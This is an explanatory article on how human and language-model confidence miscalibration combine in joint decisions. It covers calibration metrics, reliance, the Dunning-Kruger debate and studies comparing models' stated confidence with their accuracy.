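# How human and model miscalibration combine in joint decisions

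## What does it mean for a person or a model to be miscalibrated?

A joint decision is one that draws on both a person's judgement and an AI model's, regardless of which makes the final choice. Examples include a doctor reading a scan with a model's help and someone checking a hunch against a chatbot. Confidence matters most when the two judgements disagree, because the outcome then often depends on how confident each one is. Both people and models can be miscalibrated, meaning more or less confident than their accuracy warrants.

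Suppose a radiologist is 80% confident that a scan is clear, while a diagnostic model gives a 90% probability that the same scan shows a tumour. Based on these figures alone, the model's answer would be the better choice. But suppose hospital records show that the radiologist was right about 85% of the scans she called with 80% confidence, while the model was right about only 70% of those it called with 90% confidence. Given these records, the radiologist's answer is the better choice.

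### Calibration and sensitivity

A person or model is calibrated when stated confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write this condition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* as P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every value of p. Miscalibration is a systematic gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap is called overconfidence when confidence is higher than accuracy, as with the diagnostic model above, and underconfidence when it is lower, as with the radiologist. Miscalibration is a property of many answers taken together, since a single answer can only be right or wrong.

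Metacognitive sensitivity is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, whatever its average level. A person can be well calibrated without being sensitive, or the reverse. Suppose Ruth says she is 70% confident in every answer and is right 70% of the time. Her calibration is perfect, but her sensitivity is zero because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong. Now suppose Omar is right half the time, and says 95% whenever he is right and 85% whenever he is wrong. He is very overconfident, with an average confidence of 90% against an accuracy of 50%, but his sensitivity is perfect. On yes-or-no questions, a colleague who knew Omar's habit could keep his 95% answers, reverse his 85% answers and never make a mistake.

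A common measure of sensitivity is the area under the curve (AUC), which *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) uses for AI models. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ruth's AUC is 0.5, which is chance level, and Omar's is 1.

Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that poor calibration leads the reader to misinterpret a stated confidence, and that zero sensitivity makes it entirely uninformative. The second claim is slightly too strong, because a colleague can still learn from Ruth's 70% that she is more accurate than an adviser who is right 60% of the time, though not which of her answers to check.

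The two defects also differ in how easy they are to repair. Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy that has gone with it in the past, so it needs only a track record. Omar's 95% becomes 100%, and his 85% becomes 0%. This does not help Ruth, because she always states the same confidence. Li and Steyvers make this point about AI models, whose sensitivity usually improves only with changes to architecture or training. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can fix the calibration of weather forecasts after the fact but cannot add resolution, the forecasters' word for sensitivity.

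### Scoring confidence

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues sort answers into bins of equal width by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a third judge, Lena, answers 100 questions.

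| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41–60% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 61–80% | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 81–100% | 50 | 90% | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

Lena's ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.14, or 14 points, but her overall confidence (76%) exceeds her overall accuracy (64%) by only 12 points. The figures differ because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so her slight underconfidence in the lowest bin adds to the total instead of offsetting her overconfidence in the others. ECE therefore measures the size of the miscalibration but not its direction. It can also hide a large gap in one bin, so Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest single gap (20 points for Lena) when the stakes are high.

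The choice of bins also affects ECE, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition left this choice ambiguous. With ten bins, Omar's 85% and 95% answers fall into separate bins and his ECE is 0.45. With five bins, the same answers share a bin and his ECE drops to 0.40. Published ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same binning.

A model can have both high accuracy and low expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that image classifiers had become more accurate than earlier ones but also more overconfident. In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported families of image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

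ECE doesn't measure sensitivity, which is why Ruth can get a perfect zero. The Brier score reflects both calibration and sensitivity. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. The score is also "strictly proper", which means that forecasters should expect a worse score if they state anything other than their best estimate (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*).

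The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, so larger values are worse. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distance between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. It is large when accuracy differs greatly between confidence levels. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is overall accuracy, and does not depend on confidence. If each of Lena's answers is assigned the average confidence of its bin, the split for the three judges is as follows.

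| Judge | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Omar | 0.3625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3625 |
| Lena | 0.0235 | 0.0039 | 0.2304 | 0.25 |

Omar has the worst score and the most to gain from recalibration. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the calibration term is exactly the amount that recalibration would take off the score, so recalibration brings Omar's score to a perfect zero and leaves Ruth's unchanged. Lena varies her confidence finely but does no better than someone who says 50% every time. Siegert calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration term, and Lena's resolution falls well short of hers.

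When confidence varies within a bin, the three parts no longer add up exactly. Resolution also doesn't measure whether confidence is higher for right answers or for wrong ones. If Omar said 85% when right and 95% when wrong, his resolution would stay the same, but his AUC would fall from 1 to 0. Forecasters call the calibration term "reliability", but *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) lists "reliability" among the names for sensitivity.

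Another problem with sensitivity is that it tends to rise when the questions get easier. A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings in the data. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is called metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the decision, and 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence was lost before the rating.

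The correction can reverse a ranking. Servajean and Servajean gave three language models simple two-choice tasks on sentences and found efficiencies from about 0.65 to about 0.90. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on one task had a higher AUC than Mistral-Medium-2508 on another, but a lower efficiency. Still, no measure is free of flaws. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on human data. All were valid in that they dropped when Rahnev corrupted the confidence ratings, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task.

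### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean at least three things, which Moore and Healy distinguish in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) using the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five right when he got three shows overestimation. A student who thinks she got the top score when half the class beat her shows overplacement. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. In the standard test, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile, and these ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

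On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but underplace themselves, believing they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this by imperfect information, which can produce both errors without vanity or false modesty. Suppose someone expects to score five out of ten but scores two. She has only a rough sense of how she did, so her guess falls between the two figures, perhaps at three. She knows even less about how others did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, and she both overestimates her score and underplaces herself.

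Studies of joint decisions usually measure confidence in one answer at a time, and this measure cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone overrates both her chance of being right and the precision of her knowledge. The counterpart of overplacement is the belief that one is better than the model at the task. The theory was built for comparisons with other people, so the same reversal between hard and easy tasks may not appear when people compare themselves with a model.

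Asking people for a single rating of their overall performance loses even more information. Fleming and Lau point out that one such rating cannot distinguish people's general tendency to rate themselves highly from a failure to notice their errors. The Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate their results most, is based on such ratings.

### Advice, delegation and combination

A confidence error causes different harm depending on the form a joint decision takes. In one form, the radiologist sees the model's output as advice and then makes the final decision herself. Researchers often study this with the judge-adviser design, in which a person answers, sees an adviser's answer and then answers again. The radiologist may misread the model's confidence even when it is well calibrated.

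Under delegation, a rule decides which party handles each case alone. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand control to doctors when its confidence is low. If the cut-off is 90% and the network is overconfident, it keeps cases it should pass on. A hospital that knows this can raise the cut-off, but it can do little about a network with poor sensitivity, which hands over the wrong cases wherever the cut-off is set.

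The remaining form is combination by software: a program takes both answers, with both confidences, and computes one verdict. The program can recalibrate each party from its record before it weighs them. (Terms vary here. Servajean and Servajean keep "joint decision-making" for cases where human and AI act as co-agents, and call the advice arrangement "AI-assisted".)

In the advice form, a less accurate model can improve joint decisions more than a more accurate one. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on every sort of case. Model A is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence, so the person does best by always following it, which gives 75% accuracy. Model B is right only 70% of the time, but it reports 90% confidence on half the cases and 50% on the other half, and is right at those rates. Following Model B on the confident half and ignoring it on the rest gives 0.5 ×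 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 80%. Li and Steyvers derive the general result and call such cases inversions. Inversions disappear when the person has almost nothing to contribute, because then only the model's accuracy matters. The derivation also makes the strong assumption that the person is perfectly calibrated and knows exactly when to switch.

### Reliance and complementarity

Over-reliance is following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts unwise delegation as over-reliance. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*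 (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a related concept, automation bias, as a tendency to favour a technological source's recommendations over one's own judgement.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) looks for both errors by starting from the person's first answer and examining the cases where only the person or only the model was right. Counting how often people agree with a model would not reveal either error, because they may have already held the same view.

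| First answer and advice | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, model wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Person wrong, model right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance (a form of under-reliance) |

Scoring reliance case by case can judge people unfairly. If a person follows a model that is right 95% of the time and gives no sign of when it will fail, this scoring counts her as over-relying on one case in twenty if her own first answers there were right. Following the model may still be the best policy open to her. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) avoids some of this problem by asking whose performance is better. Under its definition, a user over-relies by trusting inferior AI performance and under-relies by failing to use superior AI performance, like a doctor who rejects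 an accurate AI diagnosis. The case-by-case definition is easier to score in an experiment.

Complementarity means that a person and a model are more accurate together than either is alone. If the radiologist is right on 80 scans in 100, the model is right on 85, and their errors are independent, then both are right on 68 scans and both are wrong on 3. Only the radiologist is right on 12, and only the model is right on 17. Always following the model gives 85 correct answers. To do better, the pair must choose the right answer in at least 18 of the 29 disagreements, relying mainly on how sure each party seems.

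## Do the least skilled people overrate themselves most, or is the pattern a statistical artefact?

Many people believe that those who know least are the most sure of themselves, an idea that goes back to Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). If so, confidence would be a misleading guide in joint decisions, because the people who most need a model's help would be the most ready to overrule it. Psychologists have argued about the idea for more than twenty years. Most accept that low scorers overestimate their results more than high scorers do, but they disagree about whether this Dunning-Kruger pattern shows that low scorers lack insight or would appear even if everyone knew themselves equally well.

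### The 1999 studies

Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell University undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar. In the humour study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and their scores measured how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Each student then guessed their percentile among Cornell students, where 50 meant average. Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by score and compared each quarter's average guess with its average true percentile. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, but their average guess was the 58th.

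In the other three studies, students guessed how their test score would rank.

| Test | Students | Bottom quartile: actual | Bottom quartile: own guess | Top quartile: actual | Top quartile: own guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (law school admission questions) | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 86th | 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 89th | 70th |
| Logic (card problems) | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 90th | 79th |

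The bottom quartile's guesses in the table are far too high but still lower than the top quartile's. Popular versions of the finding often get this wrong and say that the worst performers rate themselves above the best. The nearest thing to an exception is how many of the 20 law school questions students thought they had answered correctly. The bottom quartile guessed 14.2 and the top quartile 14.0, when the real figures were 9.6 and 16.9.

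Kruger and Dunning explained the pattern with a "dual burden". Writing a grammatical sentence and noticing an ungrammatical one take the same knowledge, so a student who lacks it makes mistakes and fails to see them. Since she chose the answers that looked best to her, she will assume she did well.

Kruger and Dunning explained the top quartile's errors differently. These students knew roughly how many questions they had got right, but assumed that their classmates had done about as well. In the grammar study they guessed that they had 16.9 right answers out of 20 and actually had 16.4, yet they ranked themselves 19 percentile points too low. Some weeks later, both groups graded five classmates' tests. Top-quartile students then raised their estimates of their own rank, while bottom-quartile students did not lower theirs. The bottom quartile also graded less accurately. Their grades correlated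 with the true scores at 0.37 on average, compared with 0.66 for the top quartile.

The most direct evidence for the dual burden came from a training experiment with the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and a rule and must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. After the test, half of the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems. All of them then marked each of their own ten answers as right or wrong. Students in the bottom quartile had averaged 0.3 correct answers. Those with training judged 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those without. The trained students also lowered their estimates of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

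So people who learn the right method can spot errors they missed before. It is less clear whether missing errors explains why people overestimate themselves on ordinary tests. A score of 0.3 out of ten suggests that these students consistently applied a wrong rule, and someone who does that will feel sure of every answer. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, accept that low skill and high confidence can go together in such cases, but regard these cases as exceptions. On most tests, weak performers are partly guessing.

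Kruger and Dunning also reported that, among the untrained students with the same test score, those who marked their own answers less accurately overestimated themselves more. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two measures are not independent. If a student got every answer wrong, the number she marks accurately is the number she believes to be wrong, so marking more answers accurately necessarily means estimating a lower score.

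### The regression critique

The main objection is regression to the mean, in which people picked for an extreme value on one measure tend to be less extreme on any imperfectly correlated measure. Self-estimates correlate imperfectly with scores, so people picked for very low scores will, on average, have self-estimates that are less extreme than their scores. Kruger and Dunning conceded that regression "virtually guarantees" some overestimation at the bottom. But they argued that regression alone should produce errors of equal size at both ends, whereas the bottom quartile's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quartile's.

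Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, answered that a second ordinary fact explains the imbalance: people in general rate themselves as better than average. (This Krueger is not the Kruger of the original paper.) A worked example shows how the two facts combine. Put scores and self-estimates on a standard scale, with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let them correlate at 0.2, close to the 0.19 between grammar scores and guessed ranks in the 1999 study, and let everyone rate themselves 0.4 standard deviations too high. The expected self-estimate of someone with score z is then

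self-estimate = 0.4 + 0.2 × z

In a standard normal distribution, people in the bottom quartile score −1.27 on average. Their average self-rating is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, which is the 56th percentile. People in the top quartile score +1.27 on average, and their average self-rating is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, which is the 74th percentile.

| Quartile | Actual percentile | Self-estimate, noise only | Self-estimate, noise and optimism | Error with both |
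|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 40 | 56 | +43 |
| Second | 37.5 | 47 | 63 | +26 |
| Third | 62.5 | 53 | 68 | +5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 60 | 74 | −13 |

Everyone in this example has the same optimism and the same amount of noise in their self-estimate, so nobody has less insight than anyone else. Yet the bottom quartile's error is more than three times the top quartile's. Take away the optimism, and the errors at the two ends become equal. (Turning each person's estimate into a percentile before averaging gives 54 and 68 instead of 56 and 74, which leaves the pattern intact.)

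In a replication with real people, Krueger and Mueller also found that the imbalance disappeared once they removed either regression or the general optimism. The dual-burden explanation requires a variable that links low skill to inflated self-estimates, and none of the candidates they tested provided that link.

In the same example, if a task makes everyone rate themselves 0.4 standard deviations too low, the bottom quartile places itself at the 26th percentile and the top quartile at the 44th, so the best performers now seem to be the unaware ones. Burson, Larrick and Klayman reported this reversal in 2006 on tasks that people found especially hard, and proposed that noise plus a general bias is enough to explain the errors at every skill level. The dual-burden explanation gives no reason to expect the reversal.

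### Four sources of the pattern

"Regression" is often used loosely in this debate. At least four separate effects can produce or exaggerate the pattern in the quartile plot, and correcting for one may not correct for the others.

Luck in the test can make low scorers seem to overrate themselves more than they do. Suppose a student has the skill to get 12 questions right out of 20 and guesses that she got 12, but has a bad day and gets 9. Her bad luck pushes her towards the bottom quartile and also makes a sound judgement of her skill look like an overestimate of three. The quartile method is prone to this mistake because it uses the same score twice, to sort people and to calculate their error. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping".

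With a reliable test, this effect is small. If two versions of a test correlate at 0.75, people in the bottom quartile who knew their own skill exactly would still seem to overrate themselves, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations (0.25 × 1.27). The bottom quartile's error in the worked example was 1.4.

Noise in the self-estimates matters more, and a perfect test would not remove it. People seldom know how well they did, and a single overall guess may be accurate by luck. When people are uncertain, they default to a middling guess, so their guesses vary less than their scores. Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, cite a meta-analysis of 41 studies in which self-estimated and measured intelligence correlated at only 0.33.

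The better-than-average bias determines where people's guesses about their own performance cluster. When that default guess is above the true average, it is far too high for weak performers but close to correct for strong ones.

The limits of the scale can also produce the pattern. A student who usually scores 97 out of 100 can guess 15 points too low but not 15 points too high. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, studied this with 665 economics students in Moscow. Halfway through a statistics exam, the students predicted their grade, and they earned a bonus point if they came within three points. The model set each student's guess to the true grade plus random error, and moved any guess that fell off the scale back inside it. This produced the familiar curve, with weak students guessing too high and strong students too low. Magnus and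 Peresetsky concluded that the effect is a statistical artefact that needs no psychological explanation.

That conclusion is too strong for their evidence, because the limits only matter near the ends of the scale. In their simplest model, the random error had a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, so a student heading for a grade of 10 would guess about 11.5 on average, an overestimate of only 1.5 points. Their closest fit to the students' curve needed an error of about 30 points, more than double the 13 points by which the students' predictions really varied around their grades. The limits probably have a larger effect when people guess percentiles, because a quarter of the group is then within 25 points of each end and guesses are much more scattered.

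### Testing for the pattern without the artefacts

The standard fix for double dipping is split scoring, in which one set of questions sorts people by skill and a separate set supplies the score to compare with their self-estimate. McIntosh and colleagues did this with 151 students and graduates, who solved 48 puzzles in the sorting round and 90 in the main round. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one missing and two candidates to fill the gap. People who did worse in the sorting round still tended to overestimate themselves more in the main round. Skill in the sorting round correlated at −0.57 with how much people overestimated their rank and at −0.43 with how much they overestimated their score. Luck in the test therefore does not fully explain the pattern.

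Split scoring doesn't remove the noise in self-estimates, so McIntosh and colleagues also measured insight directly, by having participants rate their confidence in each of the 90 answers on a four-point scale. Weaker performers had lower metacognitive sensitivity, which correlated with performance at 0.66. But someone who can barely tell which shape fits also has little information for judging whether she chose correctly. Metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for how much information people had, showed no clear relation to performance, so weak performers used their information about as well as strong performers did.

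Weak performers were also less confident than strong ones. The weakest, who scored barely above chance, gave an average confidence rating of about 2.3 out of 4. McIntosh and colleagues regard this as appropriate, because the best performers gave about the same rating to answers they got wrong. In a joint decision, however, a partner who takes a middling rating to mean "better than a coin toss" could give these answers too much weight.

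McIntosh and colleagues tested whether these differences in insight cause the overestimation. They used path analysis, which splits a correlation into the routes by which one variable might affect another. For estimates of rank, the route through performance contributed −0.69 and the metacognitive measures together +0.15, so poorer insight slightly reduced the pattern. They call this a refutation of the dual burden.

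A strong route through performance may not count against the dual burden. Overestimation is the self-estimate minus performance, so the route is partly built into the arithmetic, and the dual burden itself predicts self-estimates that fail to follow performance. But the dual burden also implies that, among people who perform equally well, those with poorer insight should overrate themselves more. They did not overrate their rank more, and the results for estimated scores were less clear, since none of the routes was significant in the full model.

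Another approach is to look at the whole range of scores without cutting it into quarters. If noise and a shared bias are the full explanation, self-estimates should rise with scores along a straight line, with the same scatter all the way. If weak performers have less insight, their self-estimates should scatter more widely and follow their scores less closely, which would make the line flatter at the low end. Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed checking for both in 2020:

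- The Glejser test fits a straight line, takes each person's distance from it regardless of direction, and correlates that distance with performance. A negative correlation means more scatter among weak performers.
- Quadratic regression tests whether the line bends upwards as performance rises.

In Gignac and Zajenkowski's data on general intelligence, the quartile method showed the usual pattern of the least skilled overrating themselves most, but the line relating self-estimates to test scores was essentially straight, and the scatter around it did not differ significantly across ability levels. Hofer and colleagues later tested several kinds of intelligence in 281 participants. The quartile method indicated a Dunning-Kruger effect in general, verbal and spatial intelligence, but the newer tests gave some support for it only in verbal intelligence.

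Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, ran the same comparison on creative thinking. People in two online samples, of 425 and 317, thought up unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a car tyre, and raters scored their ideas. Participants judged their own creativity before and after the task, in general and compared with others. With the quartile method, the pattern appeared in all eight analyses. With quadratic regression, a bend appeared in one analysis but did not reappear in the second sample.

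The scatter test gave less clear results. All eight correlations were negative but tiny, between −0.05 and −0.13, and four were significant. Weak performers may well be slightly worse at judging themselves. Lebuda and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take more than 780 people.

Their participants also rated themselves slightly below average, which makes the study a useful test of the noise-plus-bias account. After the task, the bottom quartile of the larger sample overrated its rank by 24 points, and the top quartile underrated its own by 38. The top quartile therefore made the larger error, as Burson and colleagues' account predicts when people tend to underrate themselves.

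However, neither of the newer tests can distinguish noise from a psychological effect that makes overestimation shrink steadily as skill rises, because either would produce a flatter straight line with even scatter. A straight line counts against one version of the dual burden, but it doesn't prove that noise explains the whole pattern.

### The case for weaker error detection

Defenders of the dual burden have gathered more evidence since 1999. Ehrlinger, Johnson, Banner, Dunning and Kruger (2008) tested people in real-world settings, offered rewards for accurate self-estimates, and still found that poor performers overrated themselves. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites this work, along with the grading and training studies of 1999, as evidence against a pure regression account. The rewards make boasting and carelessness unlikely explanations, but they do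 less to rule out noise, because people who don't know their score can't guess it much better when paid to.

*Unskilled and unaware* (2024) examined how sure people are of their self-estimates and found that, among low performers, those whose estimates were further off were surer of them. This fits poorly with the idea that low scorers know they are guessing. But a generally confident person would both give a high estimate and rate it as accurate, so the link might reflect temperament more than a lack of insight.

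The most substantial support comes from *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021). In its model, a person starts with a belief about her ability and updates that belief by judging, with some chance of error, whether each of her answers is right. The paper compares a version in which everyone is equally good at judging their answers with one in which low performers are worse at it.

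A simplified example, which leaves out the starting belief, shows why the two variants are hard to tell apart. If everyone can correctly judge whether an answer is right 60% of the time, a student with 5 right answers out of 20 will think that 5 × 0.6 + 15 × 0.4 = 9 are right, an overestimate of four. A student with 15 right answers will think that 15 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 11 are right, an underestimate of four, although both are equally good at checking their work. If the stronger student instead judges 90% of his answers correctly, he will think that 14 are right, an underestimate of only one. Both cases produce overestimation at the bottom and underestimation at the top, so only finer detail in the data can distinguish the variants.

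Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people each. The results better fit the model variant in which low performers are worse at judging whether they are correct.

This only partly conflicts with the findings of McIntosh and colleagues. Both teams concluded that low performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they disagree about whether this contributes to the overestimation. The larger samples used by Jansen and colleagues could reveal a contribution too small to show among the 151 people McIntosh and colleagues tested. But McIntosh and colleagues measured insight answer by answer, while Jansen and colleagues drew their conclusion from which model predicted better. The tasks also differed. Weaker error detection probably adds something to the pattern on tests of grammar and logic, on top of a large effect of noise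 and optimism. Neither team showed that low performers judge themselves less accurately than their limited knowledge allows.

### The hard-easy effect

Noise has the same effect on questions as on people. Confidence tends to exceed accuracy on hard questions and fall short of it on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy describe the same pattern in people's estimates of their whole-test scores. Kruger and Dunning connected the effect to their own work, reasoning that a test can be hard because of its questions or because the person taking it is unskilled, and that both lead to large overconfidence.

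Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994 that random error in stated confidence can produce this effect, and that the same answers can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how the researcher sorts them. Suppose Maya answers equal numbers of questions on which her chance of being right is 60%, 75% and 90%. She states the correct figure half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

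| | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her average confidence on questions with this chance of being right | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Her accuracy on answers given with this confidence | 71% | 75% | 79% |

Maya is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones when her answers are grouped by difficulty (upper row). Grouping them by her stated confidence instead (lower row) shows that she is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%. Yet her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, so she is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall.

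Maya's expected calibration error, which follows the lower row, would be 7.5 points from unsteadiness alone. When she says 90%, she is right 79% of the time, so a partner should treat that answer as 79% likely to be right, whatever the cause. The errors in people's self-estimates are just as large whether or not the Dunning-Kruger pattern is a statistical artefact.

### What survives

People are poor judges of their own performance. Self-estimates correlated with performance at 0.43 to 0.47 in the puzzle study by McIntosh and colleagues, and at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 in the creativity study. People also overestimate themselves on average, at least when they compare themselves with others on familiar skills. Across Kruger and Dunning's logic and grammar tests, the average student guessed a rank between the 61st and the 68th percentile.

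Overestimation is not universal, however. The creativity study found slight underestimation, and the students in Magnus and Peresetsky's study predicted an average grade of 38.6 when the true average was 39.8. The Dunning-Kruger pattern can also disappear when people work with ChatGPT, so it is not a fixed trait of low scorers.

For joint decisions, the finding about sensitivity may matter more than the well-known overestimation. Even if weak performers overrate themselves no more than anyone else, their confidence is a poorer guide to which of their answers are right.

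A low score alone is weak evidence that a person lacks insight. In the worked example above, about 44% of people in the bottom quartile would place themselves below average, and so would about 25% of people in the top quartile. In an analysis published by Social Science Space, nearly 80% of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well, though the figure depends on how large an error counts as "fairly well". To find out whether a particular low scorer lacks insight, a colleague would need to know how confident that person was in each of many answers, and which answers were right.

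## How far can a language model's stated confidence be trusted?

Researchers can have a language model answer thousands of questions and rate its confidence in each answer, which gives them a fuller record than they usually have for a person. These records show that a model's stated confidence is often too high on hard questions and sometimes too low on easy ones. Models also differ greatly, so a correction that works for one model can make another's stated confidence less accurate.

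### Four ways to get a confidence figure

A language model writes by calculating probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers get a confidence figure from a model in four main ways:

- They read the probability of the answer itself, such as the token "C" on a multiple-choice question.
- They show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true".
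- They ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high".
- They ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

Chatbot users normally see only the text of one reply, so stated confidence is the only one of these figures they can see, and they often have to ask for it. Developers can get token probabilities from only some models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) could not get usable ones from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek's models.

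Token probabilities can also mislead. If a model reasons in writing and concludes that the answer must be C, the token "C" is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was weak. When Michael and colleagues could compare the two, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and slightly less well calibrated.

### Confidence and accuracy in eleven models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. The table averages the published results for all 11.

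| Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 96% | 91% |
| Questions on a reading passage | 94% | 82% |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles from a law school test | 59% | 84% |
| Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| Judging answers supplied by the researchers | 52% | 69% |

If each task counts equally, confidence in these figures averages 80% and accuracy averages 73%. Both are lower than the headline numbers, but the gap between them is similar.

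The average hides large differences between models. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with 86% confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 97% of the time with 98% confidence. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on the first four tasks in the table, by 3 to 22 points, so a user who took nine points off every model's confidence would make o3's figures worse. (The puzzle results rest on only 86 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model answered in a usable form.)

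The age-at-death task gives the clearest evidence of how difficulty affects calibration. Each model was given a person's sex and minimum age, estimated their age at death, and stated its confidence that the estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from US life tables. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. For the 20-year margin, confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. Confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true probability did, so the models were overconfident on the hardest version of the task and underconfident on the easiest. People show the same hard-easy effect.

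Reasoning models did better on this task, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for chat models. Some may have memorised the life tables, since Michael and colleagues found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and still had an ECE of 0.04. However, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites experiments by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident.

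### Models and people compared

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B science questions at high school, college and expert level. They compared the results with Moore and Healy's human data. Both the models and the people showed the hard-easy effect, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty. The comparison is rough because the people had answered different questions.

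In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and five language models yes-or-no reasoning problems from the same pool. People were right 66% of the time and 70% confident on average. The models overestimated their accuracy by from 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5).

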